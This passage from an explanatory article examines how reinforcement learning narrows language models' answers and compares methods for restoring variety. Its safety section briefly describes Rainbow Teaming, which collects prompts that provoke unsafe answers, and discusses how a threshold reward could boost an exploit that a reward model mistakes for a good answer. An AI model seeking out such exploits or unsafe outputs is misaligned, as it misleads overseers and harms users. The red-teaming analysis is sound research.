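of problems. Here variety is the best way to maximise a scalar reward, and no measure of difference is necessary. But the chance of success on any one attempt falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

**Dividing by frequency.** Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the share of answers in the group that reached the same outcome. If six of eight correct answers use one solution and two use another, each common answer earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each rare one earns 1/0.25 = 4. Training therefore favours the rare solution until the two are equally common. In general, the method is meant to make each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. In the story example, that would give 37% weddings, 33% holidays and 30% new jobs.

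In a simple grid with four equally good regions, agents trained with ordinary GRPO ended up mostly in one region, even with a bonus for randomness. Agents trained with the new method reached all four. Their distance from the intended distribution was 89% smaller, but only 29% smaller in a four-dimensional version of the grid. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse in language-model reasoning and molecule design, with no loss of performance.

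**Treating all good answers alike.** GX-Chen and colleagues instead set a threshold for a good answer. Below it, rewards stay the same. Above it, the new reward for an answer *y* is

*R*(*z*) + β × ln(π<sub>0</sub>(*z*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*)),

where *z* is the good answer that the original model was most likely to give. The second term compensates rarer answers for starting with a lower probability. With a threshold of 0.9 and β = 0.1, the holiday story keeps its reward of 0.9, while the wedding story gets 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.99. The best policy then writes each of them 45% of the time and the new-job story 10% of the time.

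When the task was to write 1 or 2, many runs with this method learned to give both numbers about equally often. The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on conversations and scored it with a reward model that they hadn't used in training. The better of two versions of the method scored 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, and gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with GRPO's 4.0. But its answers varied no more in meaning than GRPO's, and less than the untrained model's. The gain is modest, but the method needs only a small change to the reward.

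### Changing the prompt

Users can sometimes get more variety without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a model could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the rewordings also produced more answers that were hard to classify.

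A prompt can also ask for several answers at once, perhaps with a probability for each, so that the model can't give only its most likely answer. Schaeffer and colleagues' data indirectly support this. Some models responded to the plain request with a list of metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the sample appeared only in such lists, so those models could still produce the less common ideas.

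Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that changes made when a model is used can't fully solve the problem. They tested this by stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which reduced accuracy without restoring variety. This result rules out one simple fix but provides little evidence about prompts that ask for variety directly.

### Variety and safety

Whether variety is good depends on the request. If a model assigns a statement an 80% chance of being true, it should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" to four users and "no" to a fifth. But on contested questions, giving everyone the same answer can exclude views that many people hold. On a set of conversations about such questions, Think lost 78% of the base model's variety, more than its average loss across all tasks.

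A model trained on a single reward can give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest. If 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a standard reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 98% of the time. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human judgements for each example, found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people.

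Random variation isn't the same as representing several views, though. Think's answers to contested questions still contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence.

Variety also helps developers find dangerous behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, which used MAP-Elites to collect many kinds of prompt that might make a language model give unsafe answers. At first, the archive filled with useless prompts that led the judge model to label safe answers unsafe. Having the judge compare answers instead of scoring them made these errors less likely.

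But a model that gives more varied answers may also give more harmful ones. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. None of these experiments on restoring variety measured harmful answers, so the size of this risk is unknown.

The risk of restoring harmful answers along with good ones probably depends on the method. Suppose two good answers score 1 and a harmful one scores 0.05. Making probability proportional to reward would give the harmful answer a 2.4% share, while maximising the average reward would eliminate it. GX-Chen and colleagues' threshold would not boost that answer, but it would boost a harmful answer that the reward model mistook for a good one. If the original model gave a sound answer 500 times as often as an exploit with the same score, the best policy under the ordinary penalty would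 keep that ratio, while the best policy under the threshold method would give the two equally often.
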